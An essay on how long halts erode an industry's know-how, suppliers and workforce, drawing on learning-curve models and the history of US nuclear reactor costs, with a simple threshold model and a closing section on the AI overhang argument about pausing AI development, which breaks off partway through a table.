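# How long pauses erode a technology's know-how, suppliers and workforce

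## How experience lowers costs, and what a halt can take away

When an industry stops building a complicated product for years, it can lose part of its ability to build it. Experienced workers retire or change trades, suppliers close or turn to other customers, and methods that nobody wrote down drop out of use. Researchers use the term "organizational forgetting" for an organization's loss of production experience over time, which raises the cost or labor of each unit. Builders of ships, aircraft, rockets and reactors have all had to restart after long gaps. Proposals for an AI pause, meaning a deliberate halt to the largest training runs, all capability research or chip production, also raise the question of what it would take to start again.

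American nuclear power shows why the question is hard. The United States pioneered the technology in the 1950s and added capacity rapidly in the 1960s, but a long pause in construction followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) counted only two projects that had broken ground since the 1990s, each a pair of reactors at an existing station. The owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned their project in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The estimate for Vogtle in Georgia had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020, and it later rose further.

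The halt may explain only part of the high price, because US construction costs had also risen while the country was still building reactors one after another. The two new projects also used a new Westinghouse design, the AP1000, so the industry had to learn an unfamiliar design while it was resuming construction. Estimating how much the halt contributed requires understanding how experience lowers costs and which parts of that experience can be lost.

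### The learning curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published evidence that the cost of an airframe fell as cumulative output grew. The relationship he found is a power law:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Every doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by the same factor, 2^(−b). *Wright meets Markowitz*, a 2017 paper that applies portfolio theory to such technologies, uses the two common terms: the progress ratio is this factor, and the learning rate is the fraction by which the cost falls, 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32, and the eighth unit, after three doublings, costs 0.8³, or 51%, of the first. In *Profit from the Learning Curve*, Hirschmann (1964) described the same curve in terms of labor: the eighth plane takes 80% as much as the fourth,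 and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. He called this an 80% curve, which can mislead a modern reader because its learning rate is 20%.

The gains come early. The second unit costs a fifth less than the first, but a producer that has made a hundred units must make another hundred to cut the cost by a fifth again. Planners still rely on the formula for plants that nobody has built. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to magnets and lasers, using the average cost of all units so far instead of the cost of the nth unit.

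Planners assume much slower learning for reactors. Eash-Gates and colleagues found published rates between 1% and 10%, and a working group on advanced reactors uses 6%, at which the eighth unit still costs 83% as much as the first. But across 107 American plants, Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated a learning rate of −115%, meaning that the overnight cost (the cost if a plant were built at once, without interest during construction) more than doubled with each doubling of the country's cumulative capacity. A learning rate fitted to past costs reflects everything that changed while output accumulated, including safety rules and designs, so the increase does not necessarily mean that builders became worse at their jobs.

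The learning rate also limits how much forgetting alone can raise costs. At a 20% learning rate, a program that halts after eight units and forgets everything it learned from them would pay about twice as much for its ninth unit as it would have without the halt. At a 6% rate, it would pay only about 22% more. A halt can raise costs further only by removing things that were already in place when the first unit was built, such as a trained workforce or firms able to make the parts.

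### Why a count of units stands in for knowledge

Nobody can measure a factory's knowledge directly, so economists count what the factory has made. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) describes the usual reasoning, which is that cumulative production measures experience, experience leads a firm or industry to improve the technology, and the improvements cut the cost. Each of these steps is an assumption. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) notes that Wright himself was careful not to call his result a learning curve.

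The causation can also run the other way, because falling prices attract buyers and so raise output. And costs can fall for reasons unrelated to making the product, such as better methods borrowed from another industry. In most growing industries experience and calendar time rise together, so these influences are hard to separate in ordinary data. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, addressed this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War, when military needs drove demand and output rose sharply and then fell. They assembled 152 monthly series on labor productivity, along with changes in unit cost for more than 500 products. Experience accounted for about half of the average fall in cost, and a general trend over time for the other half. The effect of experience varied widely between products.

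That result supports the idea that experience lowers costs, so a producer has something to lose in a halt. But if the split holds outside wartime factories, a good part of the improvement comes from sources other than experience and could continue while the product's own assembly line is idle. A producer returning after ten years may have lost some of its know-how but still find better machine tools on the market.

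Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant that had just adopted a redesigned model and a new way of working. Defects started at around 70 per car and fell by more than 80% in eight weeks. A second shift then began work, staffed by new people who had spent one week watching the first, and almost from the start it made fewer defects than the experienced shift. Absences also had little effect. Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of the learning lay in the plant and its organization, and that experience gives managers a chance to improve production but doesn't guarantee improvement. This is reassuring about staff turnover but less so about a halt. The new workers joined a running factory where they could copy the first shift, and after a long stoppage there is no running factory to join and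 no experienced shift to copy.

The simple formula cannot represent such a loss, because its only variable is n, the number of units made so far, which never goes down. At a 20% learning rate, the ninth unit costs 49% of the first whether work on it begins next month or in thirty years. As Argote (2013) points out in *Organizational Forgetting*, the classic curve assumes that knowledge accumulates and lasts indefinitely. But Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly, and that cumulative output considerably overstates how long it lasts. Extended versions of the curve therefore give recent experience more weight than old experience, as Lapré explains in *Inside the Learning Curve*. They replace the count of units with a stock of experience that grows with production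 and shrinks over time, though economists disagree about how fast it shrinks.

### Four things a halt can erode

"Experience" lumps together several assets that disappear by different routes: know-how, suppliers, trained workers, and physical plant and tooling.

Some know-how is explicit. Drawings, procedures and computer files can survive a halt in an archive if somebody looks after them and can still read them. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people use but have not written down and pass on mainly by working together, such as a welder's feel for a difficult joint or an engineer's sense of which test anomalies matter. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of designers. They argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from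 the old one, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and developing them again would partly mean inventing them again. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* describes companies that had to reinvent or buy back knowledge they once had, but adds that some forgetting is useful because old habits can hold a company back.

Suppliers can leave an industry even while the main builder survives. In demanding industries, a supplier must prove in advance that it can meet the standard. For American reactors, the proof is the N-stamp, a certificate from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that lets a firm make safety-related nuclear components. A firm with no nuclear orders has little reason to keep paying for the certificate, the inspectors and the special machines. If it gives them up, the reactor builder loses a supplier, though the firm itself may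 do well selling ordinary valves. The firm won't return at once when demand recovers if it doubts that the demand will last. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020) similarly says that investment in the supply chain depends on a long-term commitment to build.

Losing trained workers overlaps with losing know-how, but the number of workers also matters. A handful of veterans may keep a method alive but be far too few to staff a construction site. Workers leave when the pay stops, and those with the most transferable skills can probably leave soonest. Those who stay grow older. Since beginners learn tacit skills from practitioners, a halt that outlasts the practitioners' careers does more harm than the drop in headcount alone. Project managers and regulators also lose practice. Ingersoll, in an article on reactor programs around the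 world, treats first-of-a-kind plants (the first built to a new design) as a major investment in skills, with later projects benefiting from the greater experience of managers, crews, suppliers and regulators.

Physical plant and tooling include docks, forges, molds, jigs and test stands. They rust or become obsolete, and owners scrap them when they need the floor space. Money can preserve equipment more easily than a skilled team, because workers can leave for other jobs. How much of the learning curve comes from equipment is unsettled. Lafond and colleagues cite research on the Liberty ships, the mass-produced American cargo vessels of the Second World War, which found that most of the well-known gain in labor productivity came from added capital and that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning by doing. Where that is true, a producer that maintains its equipment keeps much of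 its advantage.

### When a stall makes itself last

Building may stay stopped because buyers still do not need the product, a rival is still cheaper, or the law still forbids it, so a long stall does not prove that this erosion matters. A stall of that kind ends when its cause ends. A stall is self-reinforcing only if the halt itself has raised the cost of resuming so much that building stays stopped after the original cause has gone.

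Suppose, for example, that a unit costs $100 million and building stops because buyers will pay only $80 million. Years later demand recovers and they will pay $120 million. If erosion has meanwhile raised the cost to $110 million, the halt has done damage but building resumes. If the cost has reached $150 million, nobody orders, and the damage from the halt itself now keeps the industry shut. This happens when the price buyers will pay is above the old cost but below the new one.

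The industry may still escape this trap, because costs start to fall again once production resumes. If the first unit after the halt costs $150 million and the learning rate is 20%, the fourth costs $96 million, and a buyer who orders four pays an average of $118 million, just under the limit. A buyer who wants only one would still refuse. At a learning rate of 6%, the average for four is $140 million, so that order fails too. Whether a stall lasts therefore depends on how much the industry forgot, how quickly it can relearn, and whether anyone will pay for the expensive early units. This is one reason the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends building reactors in series and argues for state support in the early stages. The agency also describes a financial loop in which delays and overruns make investors wary, so they charge more for capital, which raises the cost of the next plant.

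In real cases, it is hard to know what the next unit would have cost if building had never stopped. Rules, wages and designs change during a long gap, and any of them can raise the price. Changing the product can cause problems even without a gap. When the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied introduced a new variant, the new cars had far more defects, and the models already in production did too for a time.

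There are three main views of why revived programs cost so much and whether the damage lasts. The first is that one halt prolongs itself, because the gap erodes skills and the supplier base, the next unit becomes too expensive to order, and the lack of orders causes further erosion. The second is that revived programs are expensive mainly because of design, regulation and management, which can raise costs even in an industry that never stopped building. The third is that capability returns once demand does. Research reported by Clement (2011) in *Is forgetting a problem?* supports this view, finding that costs at two aircraft makers soon returned to normal after strikes, though managers there had kept working throughout.

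## The view that a stall makes itself last

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency blames part of the high price of recent Western reactors on the preceding years without construction. It argued in a 2020 report that the hiatus "had significantly eroded the nuclear supply chain and the industry's capabilities", and that the general decline of industry in Western Europe and North America made the loss worse. On this account, the money spent on the first new plants also paid for rebuilding the industry. Countries that had kept building avoided that expense, and by the agency's figures the AP1000 cost little more than a third as much per kilowatt in China as at Vogtle.

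The agency also warned that the industry could lose the skills it had recovered. By 2020 several first-of-a-kind plants were complete or nearly complete, and their suppliers had regained much of their ability. The agency urged governments to order the next plants soon, because delay would "prevent the sustainment of capabilities" and raise the cost of later projects.

Jacopo Buongiorno, who directs a nuclear energy center at MIT, told a panel covered by S&P Global (2024), "For three decades, the industry didn't build anything." By the time it decided to restart, he said, it was "already behind", with fewer suppliers and workers. He also blamed cost estimates that were too low and developers who began construction with partly finished designs.

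*Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 4* (Davis, 2018) describes how a long gap in orders interrupts learning inside an engineering firm. Davis, a consultant and former US Navy reactor operator, wrote about Stone & Webster, which helped to design Shippingport, one of the first American nuclear power stations. People who had worked on Shippingport took major roles in the firm's next several plants. The firm also had its designers spend time on construction sites, so that they knew what a crew could and couldn't do before they drew the next plant. This only works while a firm has plants to both design and build. After years or decades without orders, Davis wrote, "the entire experience loop must be restarted", and only some of what engineers learn in other fields carries over. He drew on the company's own centenary history, which may flatter the firm, but the practice he describes is a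 plausible way for tacit knowledge to pass from one project to the next.

### From no orders back to no orders

A fall in orders may do no harm at first. Davis found that once the American nuclear industry had grown large, predicted delays began to shrink when annual orders dropped, because the remaining projects could more easily get the engineers, workers and parts they needed. The harm begins when people finish one project and have no other to go to. In the 1970s, when strikes slowed work at nuclear sites, skilled workers left for projects that seemed to offer steady pay. Many could take their skills to another nuclear site as long as other reactors were under construction, but would have to leave the trade once there were none.

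When an order comes after a long pause, the builder has to recruit and train a new workforce, and beginners make mistakes that take time to correct. Suppliers need training and qualification too. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts supplier training and qualification among the one-time costs of a new reactor design, along with design, testing and licensing, and estimates that such costs add 30–35% to the overnight cost of the first unit. In an unbroken series, the builder can spread these costs over later units. After a long gap, the drawings and the license may still be usable, but the builder must pay to qualify suppliers again.

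Slow construction then raises the cost of finance. The agency calculated the interest on a plant with an overnight cost of $4,500 per kilowatt. If the plant takes five years to build and capital costs 7% a year, the total investment is about $5,500 per kilowatt, of which 18.7% is interest. If it takes ten years and investors demand 10%, the total is about $7,900. Investors have some reason to be wary. In research the agency cites, the spread of reactor construction times (their standard deviation) grew from 1.3 years in the 1960s to 7.5 years in 2011–2016.

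The stall continues when buyers see the new price and order nothing, which lets the remaining skills decay further. Julie Kozeracki, an adviser in the US Energy Department's Loan Programs Office, told the panel S&P Global covered that she often heard people conclude from Vogtle that nobody should build big reactors anymore. She thought this was the wrong lesson, because the second new unit there had cost about 30% less than the first. One would expect a drop of that size if the builders were recovering lost skills. But the second unit of any new design is likely to be cheaper, so the drop can't show how much of the first unit's cost came from the pause in construction.

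Buyers may also learn the true cost too late to be deterred by it. The announced budget for Vogtle was $4,300 per kilowatt, half of the $8,600 that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency later recorded. The first order after a gap may therefore go ahead on an optimistic estimate, and the loop would begin with the second order, when buyers have seen what the first one cost.

### A model with a threshold

A small model can show how the length of a halt decides whether building resumes. In it, the stock of experience, E, changes from one year to the next as follows:

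E(t+1) = (1 − d) × E(t) + q

Here d is the depreciation rate and q is the number of units built that year. Unit cost varies as E^(−b), with b set by the learning rate as before. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real industry.

Suppose experience depreciates by 20% a year, the industry builds four units a year, and the learning rate is 20%, which makes b about 0.32. Experience then settles at 20 units, where the industry loses four units' worth each year and gains four. Now orders stop, and q falls to zero. After T idle years, the cost is (1 − d)^(−bT) times what it was, so in this example it rises by about 7.4% a year, compounded. Suppose the original reason for the halt then goes away, and buyers will pay up to 30% more than the old cost.

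| Length of halt | Experience left | Cost above old level | Do buyers return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12.8 | 15% | Yes |
| 5 years | 6.6 | 43% | No |
| 10 years | 2.1 | 105% | No |

The two-year halt ends by itself. After a five-year halt, buyers refuse the price, and waiting longer makes it worse. The threshold between these outcomes is about three years and eight months. If the loop worked this way in chipmaking, a pause shorter than the threshold would do limited damage, while a longer one could continue even after a decision to end it.

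The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. It rises to nearly eight years if experience depreciates by 10% a year, and falls to about a year and a half at 40%. The learning rate matters as much. With depreciation back at 20% and the 6% learning rate that planners use for advanced reactors, the threshold is about 13 years. Economists' estimates of depreciation differ too much for the formula to give a safe length for an actual halt.

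Building slowly can have the same result as stopping. If the industry in the example cut its output from four units a year to one, its experience would fall toward 5 and its cost would rise toward 56% above the old level. The cost would pass the buyers' limit after just over six years. Orders would then stop, even though nobody had decided to halt.

### Subsidy, ceilings and imported skill

A government or another sponsor could break the loop by paying the difference between the unit cost and the price buyers will accept. After the five-year halt in the example, that difference is 13% of the old unit cost, so covering it on four units would cost about half as much as one unit did before the halt. By the following year, the unit cost would have fallen to 28% above the old level, and buyers would return without help. After a ten-year halt, the sponsor would have to support 12 units over three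 years, at a total of about 3.8 times the old unit cost, or seven times as much as after five years.

The formula also puts no upper limit on cost, which makes it unreliable for long halts. After 30 idle years it gives a cost 8.6 times the old one. Yet an industry that has forgotten everything should be able to restart at roughly the cost of its first unit, which is only 2.6 times the settled level if the first unit corresponds to an experience of 1. At a 6% learning rate, this ceiling is only 31% above the settled level, so even complete forgetting would barely push the price past a limit of 30%. A lasting stall would then probably require some other loss as well, such as the departure of suppliers.

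A country can also buy skill from abroad. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says that some countries cannot afford the whole nuclear learning curve and may prefer to use other countries' more developed supply chains. A domestic halt then matters less, if someone elsewhere has kept building and is willing to sell. Imported skill may not cover everything, since site crews and the regulator are usually local.

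Technology may also improve elsewhere during the halt, and the wartime production data that Lafond and colleagues studied suggest this improvement can be large. If outside progress cut the cost in the example by 3% a year, the threshold would move from under four years to over six. Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It leaves out the cost of finance, which rises with inexperience. It also assumes that experience fades smoothly, but a capability can disappear all at once when a supplier closes its only suitable forge.

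### Competition between firms that learn and forget

The small model treats the industry as a single producer. *Learning-By-Doing, Organizational Forgetting and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) analyzes firms that compete with one another while they gain and lose experience. It shows that forgetting has effects beyond slowing the rate at which firms learn. A model with both learning and forgetting can produce aggressive pricing, market dominance and multiple equilibria, whereas a model with learning alone cannot.

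An equilibrium here is a set of strategies in which no firm would gain by changing only its own. When a market has several equilibria, the same technology and customers can lead to different outcomes, so knowing costs and demand is not enough to predict which will occur. A plausible reason for the aggressive pricing is that each sale adds to the seller's experience and denies a rival an order that would have kept its own experience from fading.

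Something similar happens in the small model. If buyers order four units a year whenever the cost is within their limit and none otherwise, the industry's experience can settle at 20 or decline toward zero, depending on whether it is above or below about 8.9. Without depreciation, experience would still be 20 after a halt of any length, so there would be no dividing line. The similarity is loose, because the buyers in the small model follow a fixed rule, while the firms that Besanko and colleagues studied set their prices strategically.

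The paper therefore supports, in principle, the view that a stall makes itself last, because it shows that forgetting can make an industry's fate depend on more than its costs and customers. Whether a particular halted industry is caught in a bad equilibrium has to be settled with evidence about that industry. The paper also suggests an added danger for a producer that stops alone. Its rivals may take its orders and gain experience from them, so it could return with higher costs to face competitors whose costs have fallen.

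### What the view has to establish

The view holds only if buyers would pay more than the old cost, and Western reactors may not have such buyers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that wholesale electricity prices have fallen because of low gas prices, especially in the United States, and support schemes for wind and solar power.

For the view to hold, the halt must also have caused enough of the cost increase to put buyers off. The agency's report supports this less strongly than its remarks about the hiatus suggest, because it also attributes recent overruns and delays "to a large extent" to poor estimates based on immature designs. An industry out of practice may well be worse at estimating costs and at judging when a design is ready, so some of these errors could be indirect effects of the gap. But companies also bid too low to win work, whether or not there has been a gap. The agency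 considers the causes so intertwined that measuring each one's role requires "some intuitive judgement". Better evidence would come from producers that resumed the same design after gaps of different lengths. If the view is right, their costs should rise with the length of the gap, even after allowing for changes in wages and rules.

Even if the halt raised costs a lot, an industry could restart if somebody were willing to pay for the expensive early units. The agency believes that several countries had largely rebuilt their nuclear supply chains by 2020, so the loop can be broken with enough money. Defenders of the view must therefore show that nobody will pay, or that the revivals are too small and too far apart to last. In the example above, an industry that built four units once every ten years would never get its experience back above 6, well short of the 8.9 it needs before buyers return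 without help.

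## The view that design, regulation and management explain the costs

American reactors became much more expensive while the industry was building dozens of them, so a gap in construction cannot have started the rise. The Energy Information Administration's 1986 report *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* covers 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977. The agency calculated their overnight costs in 1982 dollars to remove general inflation.

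| Construction began | Plants | First estimate ($ per kW) | Final cost ($ per kW) | Months to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 112 |

Plants begun in 1968–69 cost 70% more than those begun two years earlier. They took about nine years to build, so the typical one opened before the Three Mile Island accident. For plants begun in 1974–75, the cost had nearly quadrupled. Costs then fell slightly, but this may be misleading because the agency left out plants due to open after 1986, which were the slowest to build and probably among the most expensive.

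The later plants are a less clear case. According to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an article from the American think tank IFP, utilities began canceling reactors in large numbers in the late 1970s. The last plants were therefore built in a shrinking industry, which may already have been losing people and suppliers.

Even so, the two reactors that Georgia completed after the long gap cost less than some of those finished before it. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke puts the overnight cost of the new Vogtle units at about $7,730 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while costs for plants completed after Three Mile Island had reached nearly $11,000. Vogtle cost perhaps 50% more than the average plant begun in 1974–75, which cost roughly $5,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. That difference includes the effects of the gap, the new design and everything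 else that changed in between. The gap could still have raised costs by more than this difference, if better technology would otherwise have made reactors cheaper.

### Where the extra money went

A national average can hide learning if the industry keeps switching designs. Eash-Gates and colleagues therefore looked separately at each of the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed in the United States. Planners expect the 6% learning rate to apply beyond that capacity. Costs rose in all four groups, and the first plant was the cheapest in three of them. Plants in a group shared a reactor model but differed in other details.

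The team then examined the rise between 1976 and 1987 using the Energy Economic Data Base, a set of estimates that engineers prepared for the US Energy Department. The *Phase 9 update (1987) report for the Energy Economic Data Base Program* describes these as estimates for reference plants, representative of American construction experience at the time. Eash-Gates and colleagues took a plant with a Westinghouse reactor and split its cost into 61 accounts. Each account's share of the rise is its own increase divided by the total increase:

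share of account i = (c_i in 1987 − c_i in 1976) / (total in 1987 − total in 1976)

If the total rose by $1,000 per kilowatt and site supervision by $150, for example, supervision would account for 15%.

Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the actual rise. They cover support for construction, such as engineering design, purchasing, scheduling, supervision and temporary buildings, while direct costs cover the plant's physical parts and their installation. The estimates used the same reactor design throughout. The 72% figure is for a reference plant rather than an average of real bills, and it shows what builders spent more on but not why. The engineers who compiled the estimates blamed a combination of causes, including new safety rules, designers' reactions to them, rework, too little time between design and construction, and low morale.

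Most of the extra money went on labor. IFP cites an estimate that labor costs rose by 18.7% a year between 1976 and 1988 and material costs by 7.7%, while general inflation was 5.5%. More than half of the labor cost went to professionals such as engineers, supervisors and quality inspectors. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1987 labor made up about two-thirds of the cost of a reference plant and materials one-third. Together, these figures suggest that labor accounted for about three-quarters of the cost increase before adjusting for inflation and nearly nine-tenths after.

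### The containment building

To get closer to the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied one structure in detail: the containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. They modeled its direct cost per watt as a sum over its materials, with each material contributing:

(V / Q) × (f × p + w / v)

V is the volume of the structure, Q is the plant's electrical output, f is the fraction of the volume that the material fills, and p is the material's price. The last term is the cost of labor, where w is the hourly wage and v is the volume that one worker installs in an hour. Because several of these variables are multiplied together, the team used logarithms to divide the total change in cost among them.

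The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Until 1987 the design stayed the same, and the cost rose mainly because workers installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. But 80% of the total increase came after 1987, with the move to the AP1000, whose steel shell stands apart from the concrete so that air can flow between them and cool the reactor in an emergency. The steel had to be five times as thick, which accounted for 70% of the increase in the later period. That period includes the long gap in construction, but much of the extra cost came from a design that needed more steel regardless of the crew's experience.

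Eash-Gates and colleagues also grouped the changes by broader cause, attributing about 30% of the increase over the four decades to research and development, which includes the redesign, and about 70% to changes on site. The research and development share is net of savings from the cheaper steel and faster assembly that the new design allowed. Interruptions by safety inspectors and related staff, which count as site changes, made up roughly 30% of the total increase. IFP presents this 30% as regulation's minimum share of the rise in plant costs up to 1988, but it applies only to the containment building, whose direct cost was 3–4% of the plant's. Dividing the increase among causes also requires engineering judgment, because the same slowdown can have several causes.

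Productivity fell at nuclear sites well before the industry stopped building. Across American construction as a whole, material installed per hour fell by about 14% over the study period. At nuclear sites it fell five to six times as fast, with a sharp drop between 1979 and 1980. Forgetting is a poor explanation for that drop, since many plants were still under construction.

Forgetting is a more plausible explanation for what happened later. After Three Mile Island, crews installed steel and concrete two to three times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, they were three to four times slower for steel and eight to thirteen times slower for concrete. Crews had almost no practice in the roughly three decades between the two periods, but the later plants also used a new design with prefabricated modules that needed extra quality checks. Eash-Gates and colleagues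 list gaps in skills and training among the possible causes.

### Changing rules and poor management

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) argues that increasingly strict rules, and especially changes made during construction, priced new American reactors out of the market. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, whom IFP quotes.

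A rule costs much more to meet if it is introduced halfway through construction than if it is introduced before design begins. Engineers have to redesign the affected part, and workers may have to tear out what they have finished. Nearby pipes and cables may need to move, deliveries arrive in the wrong order, and other crews wait. Komanoff wrote that builders often used cost-plus contracts because nobody could fix the scope of the work in advance. These contracts reimburse a contractor's expenses and add a fee, so the contractor has little reason to economize. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, even moving a part that was in another's way required a record, an engineer's review, a new drawing and an approval. This could take weeks, and there were thousands of such changes.

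Estimates of the total effect are large but rough. IFP cites a 1980 estimate that regulation raised plant costs by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Pielke, drawing on research by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, reports that reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. According to IFP, the safety changes that followed the accident added only 10% to the labor and 15% to the material needed for a new plant. Altering half-built plants was probably far more expensive than including the changes from the start. But the 2.8 figure also reflects everything else that had changed since the earliest plants, so it overstates the accident's effect.

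Management made a large difference even among plants built under the same rules. The Energy Economic Data Base has two versions of one reactor entering service in 1987. The version based on the cheapest projects of the day cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months, while the version based on median experience cost $2.53 billion, or 74% more, and took 98 months. Forsyth and colleagues modeled who caused the difference, including the extra interest, and attributed 41% to design and management teams, 26% to construction subcontractors, 22% to the regulator and 11% to equipment suppliers. These shares depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. For instance, they blamed the regulator for rework caused by incomplete designs, and assuming less skilled subcontractors would raise the subcontractors' share to 38%.

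Other evidence from the period also points to management. In a 1980 survey that IFP cites, workers at nuclear sites reported losing 11 hours a week to a lack of materials and tools, 8 to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 to redoing work. Congress asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to study quality problems. Altman, Ankrum and Brach (1984) reported the results in *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*, and the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* summarizes their conclusion that the major problems stemmed from management failures at some utilities. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed construction themselves paid about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager. In an earlier and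 smaller sample, however, Komanoff found higher costs at six reactors that utilities had both designed and built.

### Why one revived program cannot settle the question

A revived program usually has a gap behind it, a new design, new rules and new contractors, all at once. Suppose each of these multiplies the cost by some factor, and let g, d, r and m stand for the logarithms of the four factors. Then:

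ln(new cost / old cost) = g + d + r + m

A single project's total cost does not show how much each factor added. If the cost has doubled, the pause may be responsible for all of the increase or none of it. The factors may also reinforce one another, since a new design is probably harder for a crew that has never built a reactor. Pielke reports that the Energy Department traced Vogtle's overruns to inexperience after a 30-year hiatus, as well as to rework, late modules and inadequate engineering before construction began, but this list does not establish how much each cause contributed.

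Isolating the effect of the pause (g) requires two programs that differ only in whether builders had stopped. The AP1000s in China come fairly close, because an industry that had kept building used the same new design, but wages and regulators also differed. A familiar design built after a gap would also be a useful case, because it would remove the effect of a new design (d).

Overruns are even less informative than costs, because they also depend on how optimistic the first estimate was. Vogtle's overnight cost was twice its announced budget, but American plants begun in 1966–67 also cost about twice their first estimates, and those begun in 1974–75 cost nearly four times theirs. An overrun of Vogtle's size was therefore normal even without a preceding gap in construction.

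A larger sample does not solve the problem if the possible causes all change together. The Energy Information Administration could not separate the effects of regulation and industry experience at the plants it studied, because both had grown steadily over time. It could estimate only their combined effect, an increase in overnight cost of about 9% a year. If experience was lowering costs, regulation must have been raising them by more than that. The agency could not separate management problems from rule changes either.

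### Whether low productivity is a symptom of lost experience

People who blame the gap can reply that poor management and low productivity result from lost experience. Inexperienced managers may start with unfinished drawings or send two crews to the same room, and a supplier new to nuclear work may deliver parts that fail inspection. The accounts would then show higher indirect costs, more rework and less material installed per hour, much as Eash-Gates and colleagues found. IFP mostly blames regulation, but it also says that long gaps destroy experience and that a contractor at Vogtle was unprepared for the difficulty of nuclear construction.

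This reply is reasonable for recent projects but cannot explain why costs rose in the 1970s, when the industry was not recovering from a pause. Experience lowered costs in those years, but other forces raised them by more. Forsyth and colleagues cite Komanoff's finding that costs fell by 7% each time an architect-engineer, the firm that designs the plant around the reactor, doubled the number of plants it had built. The Energy Information Administration found a similar benefit from construction managers' experience, but only where the utility managed the work itself.

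At Komanoff's rate or the 6% that planners assume, costs could rise only modestly if a design firm forgot what it had learned. For forgetting to double costs, the firm would have to lose the experience of about 750 plants, far more than the whole country has built. The calculation leaves out suppliers and site workers, who may have had more experience to lose.

Records from a revived project could help show whether the main problem is lost experience or rules and management. If it is lost experience, crews with earlier nuclear work should have fewer welds rejected and install more per hour than new crews working from the same drawings under the same inspectors. New crews should also improve quickly as they repeat a task. If it is rules and management, experienced crews should do little better than new ones, and output should stay low until the rules or the managers change. The comparison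 should use tasks whose drawings have not changed, because a second reactor also benefits from corrections made on the first.

Researchers could also check how the same contractors perform on large projects in industries that never stopped building. If they are just as slow there, the nuclear gap is probably not to blame. Researchers could also repeat the 1980 survey of lost hours at a revived site. The industry was still building when the original survey was done, so if the new crews lose similar amounts of time for similar reasons, a gap is not needed to explain the delays. If they spend much more time correcting their own mistakes, that would be better evidence that skills had been lost.

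## The view that capability returns with demand, and the AI overhang argument

An industry that stops building something rarely has to start again from nothing. It has drawings, test results and finished examples to take apart, so relearning should be easier than it was for the first builders to find out which designs worked. Higher pay can bring back retired workers and attract people from neighboring trades, and suppliers may reopen a line for a customer who signs a long contract. During the pause, other industries keep paying for better materials, machine tools and computers. The aircraft makers whose costs soon recovered after strikes fit this account, though strikes are short pauses.

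The small model of forgetting can show when this view holds. If progress elsewhere cuts the product's cost by a fraction g each year, then T idle years multiply the cost by:

[(1 − g) × (1 − d)^(−b)]^T

In the earlier example, forgetting alone raised the cost by about 7.4% a year, so outside progress of about 7% a year would cancel out the increase. Faster progress would let the industry resume at a lower cost than before, and a longer halt would lower the cost further. The view is therefore most plausible for products that depend mainly on inputs other buyers pay to improve, and least plausible for those that need a specialized crew.

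### The overhang argument

The best-known version of this view is the AI overhang argument. During a pause, a gap called an overhang opens between the AI that developers have built and the AI that available chips and methods would allow. Opponents of a pause argue that once the pause ended, developers would close this gap by making several years of progress almost at once, leaving researchers little time to study each generation of models before the next one appeared.

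The argument relies on steady improvement in chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy in graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same budget would buy 2.3 times as much after a three-year pause and 16 times as much after ten years. In the formula above, this makes g about 24%, more than three times the rate needed to offset forgetting. Researchers also keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation, which adds to the gap.

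This is nearly the opposite of a self-reinforcing stall. Both accounts could be partly right about AI, because a pause might scatter research teams while chips kept improving.

### What an AI pause would stop

The likely size of the jump depends on what kind of pause it is.

| Kind of pause | What continues | Possible source of a jump | What might erode |
|---|---|---|---|
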